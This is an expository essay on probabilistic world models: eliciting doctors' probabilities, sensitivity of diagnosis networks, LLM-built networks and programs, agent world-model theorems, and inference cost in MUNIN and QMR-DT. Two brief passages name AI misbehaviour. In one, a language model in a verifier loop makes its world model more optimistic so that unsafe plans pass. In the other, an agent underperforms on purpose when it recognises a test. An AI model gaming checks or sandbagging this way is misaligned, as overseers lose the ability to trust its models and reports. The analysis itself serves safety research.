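The Netherlands Cancer Institute treated about 80 patients a year for cancer of the oesophagus, and about a quarter of them developed more or less serious complications from their therapy. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes working with two of the institute's doctors to build a network to help choose treatments. The network has over 70 variables and 4,000 probabilities. The part the researchers tested, which works out how advanced a cancer is, has 39 variables and 900 probabilities.

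Getting the structure took 11 interviews of two to four hours each. The interviewers asked questions such as "What could cause this effect?" and used the answers to draw the arrows.

The probabilities were much harder to get. There were too few patients to estimate them from records, and the medical literature helped surprisingly little. A paper might report that 70% of patients with oesophageal cancer smoke, but the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. Papers also often gave how common a symptom was among people with a disease, but not among people without it.

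That left the doctors as the source of the probabilities, but the standard ways of questioning them failed for more than a year. When the interviewers asked them to mark probabilities on a line labelled 0, 50 and 100, the doctors said it gave them very little to go by, and they tended to space their marks evenly. Mathematical notation confused them. Asking them to imagine 100 patients didn't work because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands, and they couldn't picture that many people with it. The interviewers also had them choose between bets on a patient's condition until they had no preference, which the doctors found unnatural and sometimes unethical. This method was also far too slow for thousands of probabilities.

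The researchers then wrote each question in plain language. For example, they described a patient with a certain tumour and asked how likely it was to have reached a particular layer of the oesophagus. Beside the question was a vertical scale with both words and numbers:

| Words | Number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
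| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

The doctors could now give 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, and they finished in five interviews of about two hours. They also devised a shortcut, saying for example that patients with one type of tumour were 10% worse off than patients with another, and the researchers calculated one group's probabilities from the other's. This produced 241 of the 900 probabilities. The interviewers spent more time than the doctors, with about 10 hours of preparation for each interview and another two to five hours processing the results. The amount of work involved is one reason people now look to language models for probabilities.

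In the first test, the network's most likely stage matched the hospital's records for only 80 of 156 patients, or 51%. The researchers found that some of the recorded stages were wrong. Many records also included a fact, such as whether the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes, but left out which test had revealed it, so the network couldn't use it. The researchers corrected the records, added three variables for missing tests, and entered the facts as test results. The network then got 132 patients right, or 85%.

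This improvement came from better data and a more complete structure, not from refining the doctors' original numbers. But 85% is probably optimistic, because the researchers used the same patients to find the problems and to test the solutions. The figure also measures only how often the most likely stage was correct. In *Evaluation Scores for Probabilistic Networks*, van der Gaag and Renooij recommend scores that also take the probabilities into account. If you only count correct answers, a network that gives the right stage 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%, even though the two would lead to very different estimates of risk.

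### How accurate are expert probabilities?

Experts are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Van der Gaag and colleagues note that some experts consistently guess too high, and others are overconfident, giving likely events too high a probability and unlikely ones too low. The scale can also affect the answers. About a fifth of the doctors' direct answers other than 0 and 100 fell exactly on one of the scale's labelled points.

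The researchers could check 368 of the 900 probabilities against patient records. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each from the records, and the doctors' answer fell inside it 68% of the time. If the doctors had been almost perfect, the figure should have been close to 95%. The test was lenient in that the intervals were 25 percentage points wide on average. But it was harsh when none of the recorded patients had a complication, because the formula then gives an interval containing only zero, and even a sensible answer of 1% counts as a miss. Still, the result suggests that many of the doctors' numbers were only roughly right.

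Structured protocols are designed to get better judgements from experts. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, analysts first ask the experts questions whose answers the analysts already know. Experts reply with ranges, and an expert's 90% ranges should contain the true answer about nine times in ten. The analysts then give more weight to experts who pass this test with narrow ranges, and can ignore those who fail. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies more on discussion. Experts write down their judgements privately, compare their reasons with the help of a facilitator, and then agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing them. The Dutch doctors skipped the private stage and agreed on each answer aloud, so nobody could see how much their initial judgements differed.

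Cooke's method measures calibration, but its test questions need known answers, so they are mostly about ordinary quantities. Someone who estimates repair times well may still be bad at estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Both protocols take much longer per number than the Dutch scale, so they are impractical for thousands of probabilities. Van der Gaag and colleagues suggest getting rough numbers first, varying each one to see how much the output changes, and using slower methods only for the numbers that matter.

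### When rough numbers are good enough

Experiments on diagnosis suggest that most of the probabilities can be quite rough. In the 1996 paper *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) added random errors to three networks for liver and bile diseases. Even the smallest errors typically multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns 50% into 91% or 9%. Yet the average probability that the networks gave to the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. Henrion and colleagues conclude that including the right diseases, findings and links matters more than having precise numbers.

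One reason is that a diagnosis usually draws on a lot of evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a disease 99% likely, and the builders then discover that the disease is only half as common as they thought. The probability falls to about 98%, which doesn't change what the doctor does. Another reason is that random errors partly cancel when you average over many patients.

Neither reason helps much with a bound on harm. A guardrail, which blocks an action if its estimated risk is over a limit, has to get individual actions right. If it underestimates one risk and overestimates another, it may allow the dangerous action and block the safe one. And someone predicting a rare accident has no symptoms to use in correcting a bad starting probability. In the battery example, the verifier approved a sale with a risk of at most 6 in 10,000. If the line is twice as likely to fail as the model assumes,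 the risk is 12 in 10,000, which is over the limit.

Henrion and colleagues warn that prediction may be more sensitive to errors than diagnosis is. The errors they tested were also random, whereas experts' errors may all be in the same direction. They generated their test patients from the original network, so its structure was guaranteed to be correct. Even then, errors in the links between diseases and findings made the networks more likely to miss a disease that was present, but had no detectable effect on the diagnosis of patients without the disease.

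Probabilities near zero need the most care. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013, first appeared in 1991), Ng and Abramson ran two experiments on 60 cases. The original network got 98.3% of them right. In the first experiment, they added random errors to every probability. Errors of about half a percentage point cut accuracy to 90%, and errors of about ten points cut it to 61%. In the second, they left every 0 and 1 unchanged and made the errors smaller near the ends of the scale. Accuracy stayed above 95% for all but the largest errors.

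The second experiment used a different scale, on which an error of 0.1 moves 50% only to about 52.5%, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But the first experiment shows why small probabilities are easily distorted by errors. Some of Pathfinder's probabilities are around one in a million, and adding half a percentage point makes such a probability about 5,000 times larger.

Ng and Abramson decided that changing the zeros had been a mistake, because a zero expresses certainty. That is fair if the zero is true by definition, but experts also say "never" when they mean "I've never seen it". Pathfinder's expert had said that certain clusters of cells never appear in most of the diseases, then found small numbers of them in unexpected places while testing the program. A mistaken zero is especially harmful because no amount of evidence can raise it. The Dutch doctors gave 412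 zeros and ones, but only 144 belonged to a variable fixed by definition. Their scale had no labels between 0 and 15, and they said they never wanted to express a probability very close to zero.

Experts can't learn probabilities this small from experience either. A pathologist who examined 50 lymph nodes every working day for 40 years would see about half a million, and would probably never see a one-in-a-million event. The best available approach is to calculate the rare event's probability from the probabilities of more common events, as the battery model does. Engineers may have records of line failures and slow repairs even if the town has never had a blackout. But errors in these probabilities multiply. If line failures and slow repairs are both twice as likely as the engineers thought, the risk of a blackout is four times as high, or 24 in 10,000.

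## Getting the model from language models and from data

The Dutch researchers spent more than a year looking for a good way to question two doctors. A language model will answer thousands of such questions in any format the researcher chooses, and it was trained on more medical literature than any doctor has read. Researchers have tried using language models in three ways: to fill in the arrows and tables of a Bayesian network, to write a whole world model as a program, and to suggest candidate models for a statistical procedure to test. All three save a lot of drafting, but someone still has to check whether the draft is true.

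### Arrows and tables

*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models can draw the arrows in a Bayesian network. For nine published networks, the researchers counted how many arrows they would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the language model's graph into the published one. Their method reproduced two small medical networks, Asia and Cancer, exactly, though the language model may have remembered Asia, a standard teaching example from 1988. Algorithms that work out the graph from data alone also did well on small networks, but much worse on larger ones. A version of their method that combined the language model with data gave the best results on six of the nine networks.

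Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested whether language models can fill in a network's probability tables. They kept the arrows from 80 published networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance, and asked the models for the probabilities. Their better method was to ask a separate question for each table entry, such as how likely a smoker is to get lung cancer, and then rescale the answers to add up to 100%.

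They compared the results with a guess that treats every value of a variable as equally likely. All five ordinary language models they tried typically came closer to the published tables than this guess. The advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the variable names, so the models were using knowledge of the subject. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their simpler counterparts.

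These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. But they were compared with a weak baseline, which treats every value as equally likely. That baseline would give the town's power line a 50% chance of failing tonight, and a much better estimate could still be badly wrong. Nafar and colleagues warn that beating the baseline doesn't make a language model fit for safety-critical work. One of the networks the language models did poorly on predicts dust explosions in industrial plants.

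The answers are more useful as a starting point for data. Nafar and colleagues treat each one as if it came from some number of imaginary records, α, and add the real records to them:

p = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

Here q is the language model's probability for an outcome, n is the number of real records, and c is how many of them had that outcome. Suppose the language model's probability that a severe patient dies under treatment is 30%, and the hospital has treated five such patients, three of whom died. If α is 10, the estimate is (3 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 40%.

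With only three real records, this mixture came closer to the published tables than 30 real records did alone. In a separate test, the researchers used the method to classify cases in nine datasets. With ten training cases, the average score rose from 0.63 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. With all the training data, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.72, a difference that could be due to chance.

The mixture still helped with 1,000 records, because unusual combinations of causes rarely appear in data and the language model's guess fills in those entries. Unfortunately, a bound on harm often depends on these entries, where nothing has corrected the guess.

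Some researchers have used language models to estimate the risks of AI, a task for which few people have the right mix of expertise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that human experts needed up to a month of part-time work to complete a single risk model. The faster alternative is to instruct a language model to answer as cybersecurity experts with different profiles, then combine their estimates.

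*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares these simulated experts with real ones on a model of ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. The comparison suggests that the simulated experts may underestimate the total risk. They also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. Every simulated expert is the same neural network with different instructions, so they are likely to share its mistakes, and their agreement is not a sign of accuracy.

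The simulated experts' estimates were also inconsistent. The researchers asked about hypothetical AI systems that could do every hacking task up to a given difficulty. A system that can do more should be at least as dangerous, but the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell as difficulty increased, while the human experts' estimates rose steadily. An explicit model makes this kind of mistake easy to spot, because anyone can plot risk against difficulty and see where it falls.

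*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes promising evidence that simulated experts' estimates correlate with those of real experts. It recommends using the same sort of structured process with simulated experts as with human ones. That seems sensible, but a high correlation isn't enough to bound the risk, because estimates that are always a tenth of the true risk correlate with it perfectly.

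### World models written as programs

Early systems of this kind used a language model to write one program that predicts what happens next in a game. WorldCoder, for example, writes the program in Python and repairs it when its predictions fail. This approach worked in simple grid games. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, each describing one rule, such as "a player who touches a skull dies".

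The language model sees short stretches of play and writes programs that might explain them. The system turns each program's prediction into a probability distribution. It then multiplies the distributions together, giving each a weight θ:

P(what happens next) ∝ P₁^θ₁ × P₂^θ₂ × P₃^θ₃ × …

A program with zero weight has no influence. The system chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable, deletes programs with very low weights, and repeats this as it collects more play.

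Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Montezuma's Revenge is notoriously hard because the player has to do many things right before scoring. From a demonstration that lasted less than a minute and never scored, PoE-World learned a model good enough for a planner to reach the first key in five of nine attempts, and in four of nine on a rearranged level it had never seen. A standard trial-and-error learning method still hadn't scored in Montezuma's Revenge after 20 million steps, though it eventually overtook PoE-World at Pong. WorldCoder's single program wrongly allowed the player to fly and fire bullets.

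At random moments in Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the whole next scene correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. Such a model can be good enough for planning, which requires finding only one route that works, but verification requires a much better model because it has to account for every way things could go wrong.

The probabilities are also less informative than they look. The researchers found that language models were better at writing ordinary programs than probabilistic ones, so each program predicts a single outcome and the system adds noise afterwards. The probability the system assigns to an unlikely event may therefore come mostly from the noise.

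The model of Montezuma's Revenge is more than 4,000 lines long. Each rule is short enough to read, but an auditor would also have to work out how hundreds of weighted rules combine. People had already done part of the modelling, because the programs work with lists of objects and their positions, and the researchers had to adjust the object detector by hand for each game.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system that writes a new model for every question. It starts from a description in English, such as the results of a canoeing tournament and some gossip about the athletes. A language model translates the facts and questions into code, describes other factors that might matter, lists what depends on what, and writes a probabilistic program. The system then runs the program to infer the answers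 from the known results.

About 80 people took part in each of the first two experiments. In the third, 20 people made up new facts, such as an injury or an energy drink, and another 20 judged their effects. The programs' answers usually matched people's judgements better than the same language model's direct answers did, and the gap was widest in the third experiment. One reason may be that the language model alone gave too much weight to surprising results. It sometimes rated a fast runner as slow after a single defeat, while a program with explicit probabilities also used the runner's other races.

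But a program can match people's judgements and still be wrong. The system doesn't compare its programs with any data beyond the story, and it accepts the first one that runs. In one program, an energy drink makes an athlete 30% stronger and a pulled shoulder muscle makes them 30% weaker. The language model made up both numbers. In another, an inexperienced canoeist is defined as someone who is both weak and lazy. These assumptions are at least easy to find and change, but omissions are harder to notice. For example, the programs often failed to carry an injury over to later matches until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about time.

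*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes connecting the language model directly to a verifier. The language model would write a world model in PRISM, a language that existing verifiers can read. The verifier would check it against the specification and return any counterexample, and the language model would revise the program and submit it again. The paper also suggests using successful checks as a reward when training the language model.

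A serious weakness of this loop is that when a plan fails the check, the language model can make the world model more optimistic instead of fixing the plan. In the battery example, it could pass by writing a world model in which repairs never take more than an hour. The reward would then train it to write world models in which nothing goes wrong. Under the proposal, the agent collects new experience in each round, but that would expose the mistake only if a long repair occurred. It would be safer to score the world model only on how well it predicts observations, and not to reward the system that writes it when a plan passes.

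### The Model Discovery Agent

Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, limits the language model to making suggestions. The rest of the system is ordinary statistics:

1. The language model proposes equations that might describe the system, leaving their constants blank.
2. A program fits the constants to the data and gives each candidate a weight, which is its approximate posterior probability.
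3. The program looks for the experiment on which the candidates disagree most, and runs it.
4. If the best candidate still predicts badly, the language model sees where it went wrong and proposes more.

Candidates get more weight if they fit the data well and have few constants. Under the standard approximation, with 25 measurements, adding a constant raises a candidate's weight only if it makes the data more than five times as probable.

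Choosing experiments well can mean far fewer are needed. Suppose one candidate model gives the speed of a reaction as 2C / (1 + C), where C is the concentration of an ingredient, and another gives it as √C. Both predict a speed of 1 when the concentration is 1, so measuring there wouldn't help choose between them. At a concentration of 100, the first predicts about 2 and the second predicts 10, so one measurement can rule out one of them.

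Murphy's chemistry test has 57 simulated reactions, each with seven settings such as temperature and acidity. The agent starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. With the same number of experiments, it generally predicted results more accurately than a rival equation-finding system or a language model that predicted them directly. After 15 experiments on one complicated reaction, the agent had found the true law with a few superfluous factors, and its error was 0.033, below the passing threshold of 0.05. The rival's law raised temperature to the power of nearly 26 and had an error of 0.75. On another reaction, the agent chose the wrong kind of curve and failed, while the rival passed.

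A second test used 30 virtual diabetes patients from a modified version of a simulator that US regulators have accepted in place of animal trials. The agent saw two six-hour episodes for each patient and then chose four more combinations of meals and insulin doses. It predicted blood glucose under 12 new combinations better than the alternatives. The agent's models predict well but are simplifications, since they have at most six hidden quantities and the simulator has 13.

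The third test, on simulated neurons, shows why modeling randomness matters. For one neuron, models that included random variation had an error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for models that left it out.

This is probably the best of the three uses of a language model, because a bad suggestion does little damage if the data can rule it out. But the agent can only weigh the candidates it has. If every candidate leaves out the same danger, and the chosen experiments never trigger it, the weights won't reveal the omission. Because different mechanisms can predict the same results, Murphy judges the models only by their predictions and notes that the tests don't establish that the agent found the true causes.

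The agent's experiments also can't hurt anyone, whereas those of a system in the real world might. With a real patient, the dose that best distinguishes two models may be fatal according to one of them.

### Why records cannot settle what actions do

Without experiments, the data may be unable to identify the right model, however much of it there is. In the hospital example, suppose that nobody recorded how severe each case was. The records now show only that 79 of 380 treated patients died, and 86 of 620 untreated ones. At least three models fit these figures exactly:

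| Model | Deaths if everyone is treated | Deaths if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat the sickest patients, and treatment helps | 12.5% | 22% |
| Doctors treat the sickest patients, and treatment does nothing | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Doctors choose patients regardless of severity, and treatment does harm | 20.8% | 13.9% |

These models all assign the same probability to each record, so the data can't change their relative weights. A Bayesian system that gives them equal weight at the start will still do so after a million records, and any other starting weights would also keep their proportions.

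The records do rule out some answers. Of every 1,000 patients, 79 died after treatment. Another 620 went untreated, and if doctors had treated them, anywhere from none to all might have died. So the death rate under do(treat) is between 7.9% and 69.9%. More records of the same kind will make those limits more precise, but won't bring them closer together.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which shows that knowing the exact probability of everything observable is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. The missing information has to come from experiments or assumptions.

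Language models can supply assumptions. Their training data includes many accounts of doctors treating the sickest patients first, so they would probably favour one of the first two models. That is useful, but it is still elicitation, and the hospital's records can't confirm the choice. A randomised trial could, because it would assign treatment by chance, regardless of severity. Data on how severe the cases were could also confirm it, if severity was the only thing that affected both treatment and death.

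### Do capable agents already contain a world model?

If a capable AI system has already learned how the world works, perhaps people could extract its world model instead of building one. Two theorems offer some support for this idea.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes good decisions even after its environment changes in known ways. They prove that if the agent can do this for a large enough set of changes, we can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its decisions. Suppose, for example, that an agent has to say whether a patient has a disease, and gets a point for being right. We tell it that a certain fraction of patients have deliberately been given the disease, and gradually raise that fraction. A good agent switches from "no" to "yes" when the total chance of disease reaches 50%. If it switches when the fraction is 37.5%, the disease must normally affect 20% of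 people, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. By trying many changes and noting when the agent's decisions switch, Richens and Everitt can recover the causal model's arrows as well as its probabilities.

The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, and if its decisions are only nearly optimal, the method can miss weak causal links. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnosis, though Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended to decisions that do, such as treatment.

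In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cover actions that change the world. Their agent pursues goals made up of several subgoals in sequence. They ask it to choose between two goals, such as having an action succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts or having it succeed more than 30 times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen, and a competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve. By varying the threshold of 30 and seeing when the choice changes, they can estimate how often the action succeeds.

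If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of subgoals the agent can handle and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. The bound shrinks as agents get better at long tasks. Richens and colleagues see this as good news for safety, because the extracted model would become more accurate as agents become more capable.

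The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. The town's power line has a 0.4% chance of failing, but the bound is 0.9 percentage points for an agent that performs perfectly on goals with up to 101 subgoals. Such an agent could therefore act as if the line never failed. To get the bound down to 0.1 points, the agent would have to perform perfectly on goals with about 8,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents needn't learn rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned a world model.

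The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, with fixed probabilities and no dead ends. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

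The procedure produces a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under each action. For the test environment, the table has up to 2,000 numbers. An environment with 40 yes-or-no variables has about a trillion states, too many for anyone to fill in the table by questioning the agent or to read the result. The table may also leave out causes that people care about. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal without knowing which of two variables that change together causes the other.

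The researchers also have to define the states first, so they still have to choose the variables, which is what Pathfinder's experts first argued about. If the agent relies on something they left out, the table won't show it. And the method assumes that the agent pursues each test goal as well as it can. An agent that did badly on purpose, perhaps because it recognised the test, could make the extracted model wrong in whatever way suited it.

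## The cost of computing answers in a large model

Some medical networks have thousands of variables, too many for any computer to go through every combination of their values. Exact methods avoid this by using the arrows missing from the graph to sum over a few variables at a time. This works less well when the variables are heavily interconnected.

### Exact inference on a small network

In the garden example, the season affects rain and the sprinkler, both of these affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Suppose someone wants the probability that the pavement is slippery. They could list all 64 combinations and add up the ones with a slippery pavement. Variable elimination instead removes one or two variables at a time:

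1. Multiply the tables for season, rain and sprinkler, and add up over the four seasons. This leaves four numbers, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler.
2. Multiply by the table for wetness, and add up over rain and sprinkler. This leaves the probabilities of wet and dry.
3. Multiply by the table for slipperiness, and add up over wet and dry.

The largest table made during elimination has 16 entries, so elimination saves little work here. But in a chain of 30 yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, listing means going through about a billion combinations, while elimination takes 29 steps with a four-entry table at each.

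The order in which a program removes variables affects how large its tables get. For a disease with 30 yes-or-no symptoms, a program that removes the symptoms first never needs a table with more than four entries. If it removes the disease first, it has to build a table covering all 30 symptoms, because they were related to each other through the disease.

### Junction trees, treewidth and MUNIN

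Elimination answers one question at a time, but a doctor may want the probability of every disease. In the 1980s it seemed that exact probabilities were out of reach for large networks. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, showed otherwise with what people now call the junction-tree method:

1. Link every pair of variables that share a child, and ignore the direction of the arrows.
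2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Group variables that all have links to each other into clusters, and arrange the clusters in a tree.
4. Pass tables between neighbouring clusters, covering the variables they share. One pass towards the centre of the tree and one back out give the probability of every variable.

The garden network has three clusters: {season, rain, sprinkler}, {rain, sprinkler, wet} and {wet, slippery}. If someone slips, the first pass carries that information back to the season.

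The largest cluster determines how much time and memory the computation takes. A network's treewidth is one less than the number of variables in its largest cluster, when the clusters are chosen to make that number as small as possible. It is 2 for the garden network and 1 for a chain of any length. If all the variables are yes-or-no, the largest table has 2^(treewidth + 1) entries. The times below assume a computer that handles a billion entries a second, and the memory figures assume eight bytes per entry.

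| Treewidth | Entries in the largest table | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 2 million | 2 milliseconds | 17 megabytes |
| 40 | about 2 trillion | 37 minutes | 18 terabytes |
| 60 | about 2 × 10¹⁸ | 73 years | 18 million terabytes |

Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's main application was MUNIN, a system that interprets electrical recordings from muscles. The 1987 paper *MUNIN* reported that probabilistic inference was realistic in networks of non-trivial size. Two years later, *HUGIN*, by Andersen and colleagues, described software that automatically converts a network into a junction tree, again using MUNIN as the real-world example.

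In the published discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, the statistician Frank Critchley calculated that even a 25-variable version of MUNIN, for a single muscle, needed 1,161 numbers. He worried that users would trust output that looked precise, and that faster computers would lead people to ask whether a model can be computed instead of whether it is sensible. Another statistician, F. P. Kelly, noted that MUNIN's clusters were small enough for the computation and asked what to do when clusters are too large.

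### What the hardness results rule out

Suppose a university has to schedule 100 exams in ten slots. A network can represent this problem by assigning each exam a slot at random, then using a chain of variables to check one student at a time for clashes. The last variable has a nonzero probability of being "no clashes" exactly when a timetable without clashes exists. So a method that quickly computed exact probabilities in every network could also quickly determine whether any set of exams can be scheduled without clashes. That problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

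Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof encodes logic puzzles as networks, so that computing an exact probability would solve the puzzle. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard when the question includes observations. Always answering "50%" guarantees an error of at most 50 percentage points, and according to the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference*, guaranteeing a smaller error on every network is NP-hard for such questions.

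These results apply to the worst possible networks, so a program can still be fast on a chain or on MUNIN. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011, first published in 1999) also warns against concluding that approximate inference is as hard as exact inference. It notes that in fluid mechanics, exact solutions are often infeasible but approximations work well.

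In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby later proved that fast approximation is possible in any network without extreme probabilities. Huggins explains that a small probability is fine if it stays about as small whatever the parents' values are, but not if it can jump from almost 0 to almost 1. Safety models contain many such jumps. In the battery example, a blackout is certain if the repair outlasts the stored energy and impossible otherwise. The battery model is small enough to solve by hand, but Dagum and Luby's result doesn't guarantee fast approximation in a large model of the same kind.

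### QMR-DT

INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, ranked diseases with an ad hoc scoring system. The knowledge base of its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), took more than 20 person-years to build. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) turned the INTERNIST-1 version of this knowledge base into a two-layer Bayesian network called QMR-DT. The top layer has 534 diseases, the bottom layer has 4,040 findings (such as symptoms and test results), and 40,740 arrows run from diseases to findings.

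The knowledge base already contained ratings, from 1 to 5, of how often each disease produces each finding. One of its developers gave a range of probabilities for each rating, and the researchers used the midpoints, from 2.5% for a 1 to 98.5% for a 5. They estimated how common each disease is from the records of about 192,000 patients discharged from US hospitals in 1984. The model uses noisy-OR to combine the effects of several diseases on a finding.

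The network treats diseases as independent, although Shwe and colleagues knew some aren't. It also treats a patient's history as an effect of disease, so an arrow runs from heart attack to smoking. That may be tolerable in a diagnostic program, but if someone used the network to choose actions, it would imply that preventing smoking does nothing to prevent heart attacks.

#### Why exact inference failed

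With 534 diseases, each present or absent, there are 2⁵³⁴ possible combinations. Shwe and colleagues calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to go through them all. A junction tree doesn't help enough, because it has to put all the possible causes of a finding in one cluster, and some findings have as many as 150, according to *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (2013). Jaakkola and Jordan examined 48 difficult cases from hospital teaching conferences. The median case needed a cluster of about 150 variables, and therefore a table with more than 10⁴⁵ entries. MUNIN had over 1,000 variables by 1991, but only about 2,500 arrows, and exact methods could still solve it.

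*A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (2013), which first appeared in 1989, presents Quickscore, Heckerman's exact method for QMR-DT. Under noisy-OR, the probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease, so the program can handle each disease separately. The probability that a finding is present is one minus such a product. Multiplying out k of these expressions gives 2ᵏ terms, so each additional finding that is present doubles the work.

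Only four of the 48 cases had 20 or fewer findings present, and Quickscore solved those in an average of 27 seconds on a 1990s computer. The median case had 36 findings present and the largest had 61. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that the cases would take an average of 50 years each. A computer a million times faster could handle about 20 more findings in the same time, which is enough for the median case but not the largest.

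#### Sampling

Shwe and colleagues therefore used sampling. Their program picks a random set of diseases and calculates how probable the patient's findings would be if the patient had exactly those diseases. That probability is the set's weight. After 40,000 rounds, the estimated probability of a disease is the share of the total weight that comes from sets containing it. Most random sets would explain the findings badly, so the program picks plausible diseases more often and adjusts the weights to compensate. With unlimited time, the estimates would converge on the exact answer.

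In the second part of the same study, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) tested the program on 23 teaching cases, each with a single disease. It ranked the right disease first in 12 cases and took an average of 94 minutes per case. The original QMR did so in 11 cases and took no more than 20 seconds. When the researchers ran the sampler again, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93 overall, but only 0.61 in one heart-attack case. Middleton and colleagues acknowledge that even close agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the estimates were right.

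In another case, every method that used the hospital statistics gave the correct disease a probability of zero, because the figures implied that no men had been diagnosed with it. Running the computation for longer can't fix this kind of error.

The sampler did badly on the harder conference cases. Shwe and Cooper improved it in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013, originally from 1991) and got reasonable results on two of those cases. Jaakkola and Jordan ran a version of the improved sampler twice on all 48 cases, with 400,000 rounds each time. They could prove upper and lower limits on the overall probability of each patient's findings, and the estimates from both runs fell roughly within those limits in only 24 cases.

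#### Variational inference

Jaakkola and Jordan's own method replaces a difficult expression with a simpler one that is never smaller. The probability that a finding is present is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x adds up the strengths of the diseases that are present and the background term. The logarithm of this expression is a curve that bends downwards, so any straight line touching the curve lies on or above it everywhere else. This gives

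1 − e⁻ˣ ≤ e^(ξx − c)

where ξ is the slope of the line and c is a constant that depends on ξ. The right-hand side is a product with one factor per disease, so a finding that is present becomes as cheap to handle as one that is absent. The program chooses the slopes that give the tightest limit, and treats up to 16 findings exactly, choosing those for which the replacement would be worst.

On the four cases with known answers, the program took 0.11 seconds when it treated eight findings exactly. A doctor who wanted the 20 most probable diseases would have found them all in its top 23. On the 24 cases where the sampler had given believable results, the doctor would have needed the program's top 30, or the top 70 from a sampler that ran for much longer. The ranking test doesn't cover the other 24 cases, because they had no trustworthy answer to compare with.

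This was good enough to encourage larger systems. *Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks* (2016) describes a medical chatbot that uses a similar method on a network planned to cover about 40,000 conditions.

However, a good ranking does not guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. Jaakkola and Jordan also calculated an interval for each disease that is certain to contain the exact probability. Across all 48 cases, about a third of the intervals were tight, but nearly half were so wide that they barely narrowed down the probability. This was partly due to rounding error in Quickscore, so better software might have narrowed some of them.

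### Neural networks that approximate posteriors

Sampling starts from scratch with every new patient. In amortised inference, developers train a neural network to go straight from data to an approximate posterior. They generate the training data by running the model many times with known settings. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* that training takes a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes little.

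The time savings can be large. In one test in *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), training a network took about 12 hours on a desktop graphics card. The trained network then took about 4 seconds per dataset, compared with about 35 minutes for Stan, a standard sampling program. At those speeds, the network takes less total time than Stan, including training, once there are about 21 datasets to analyze.

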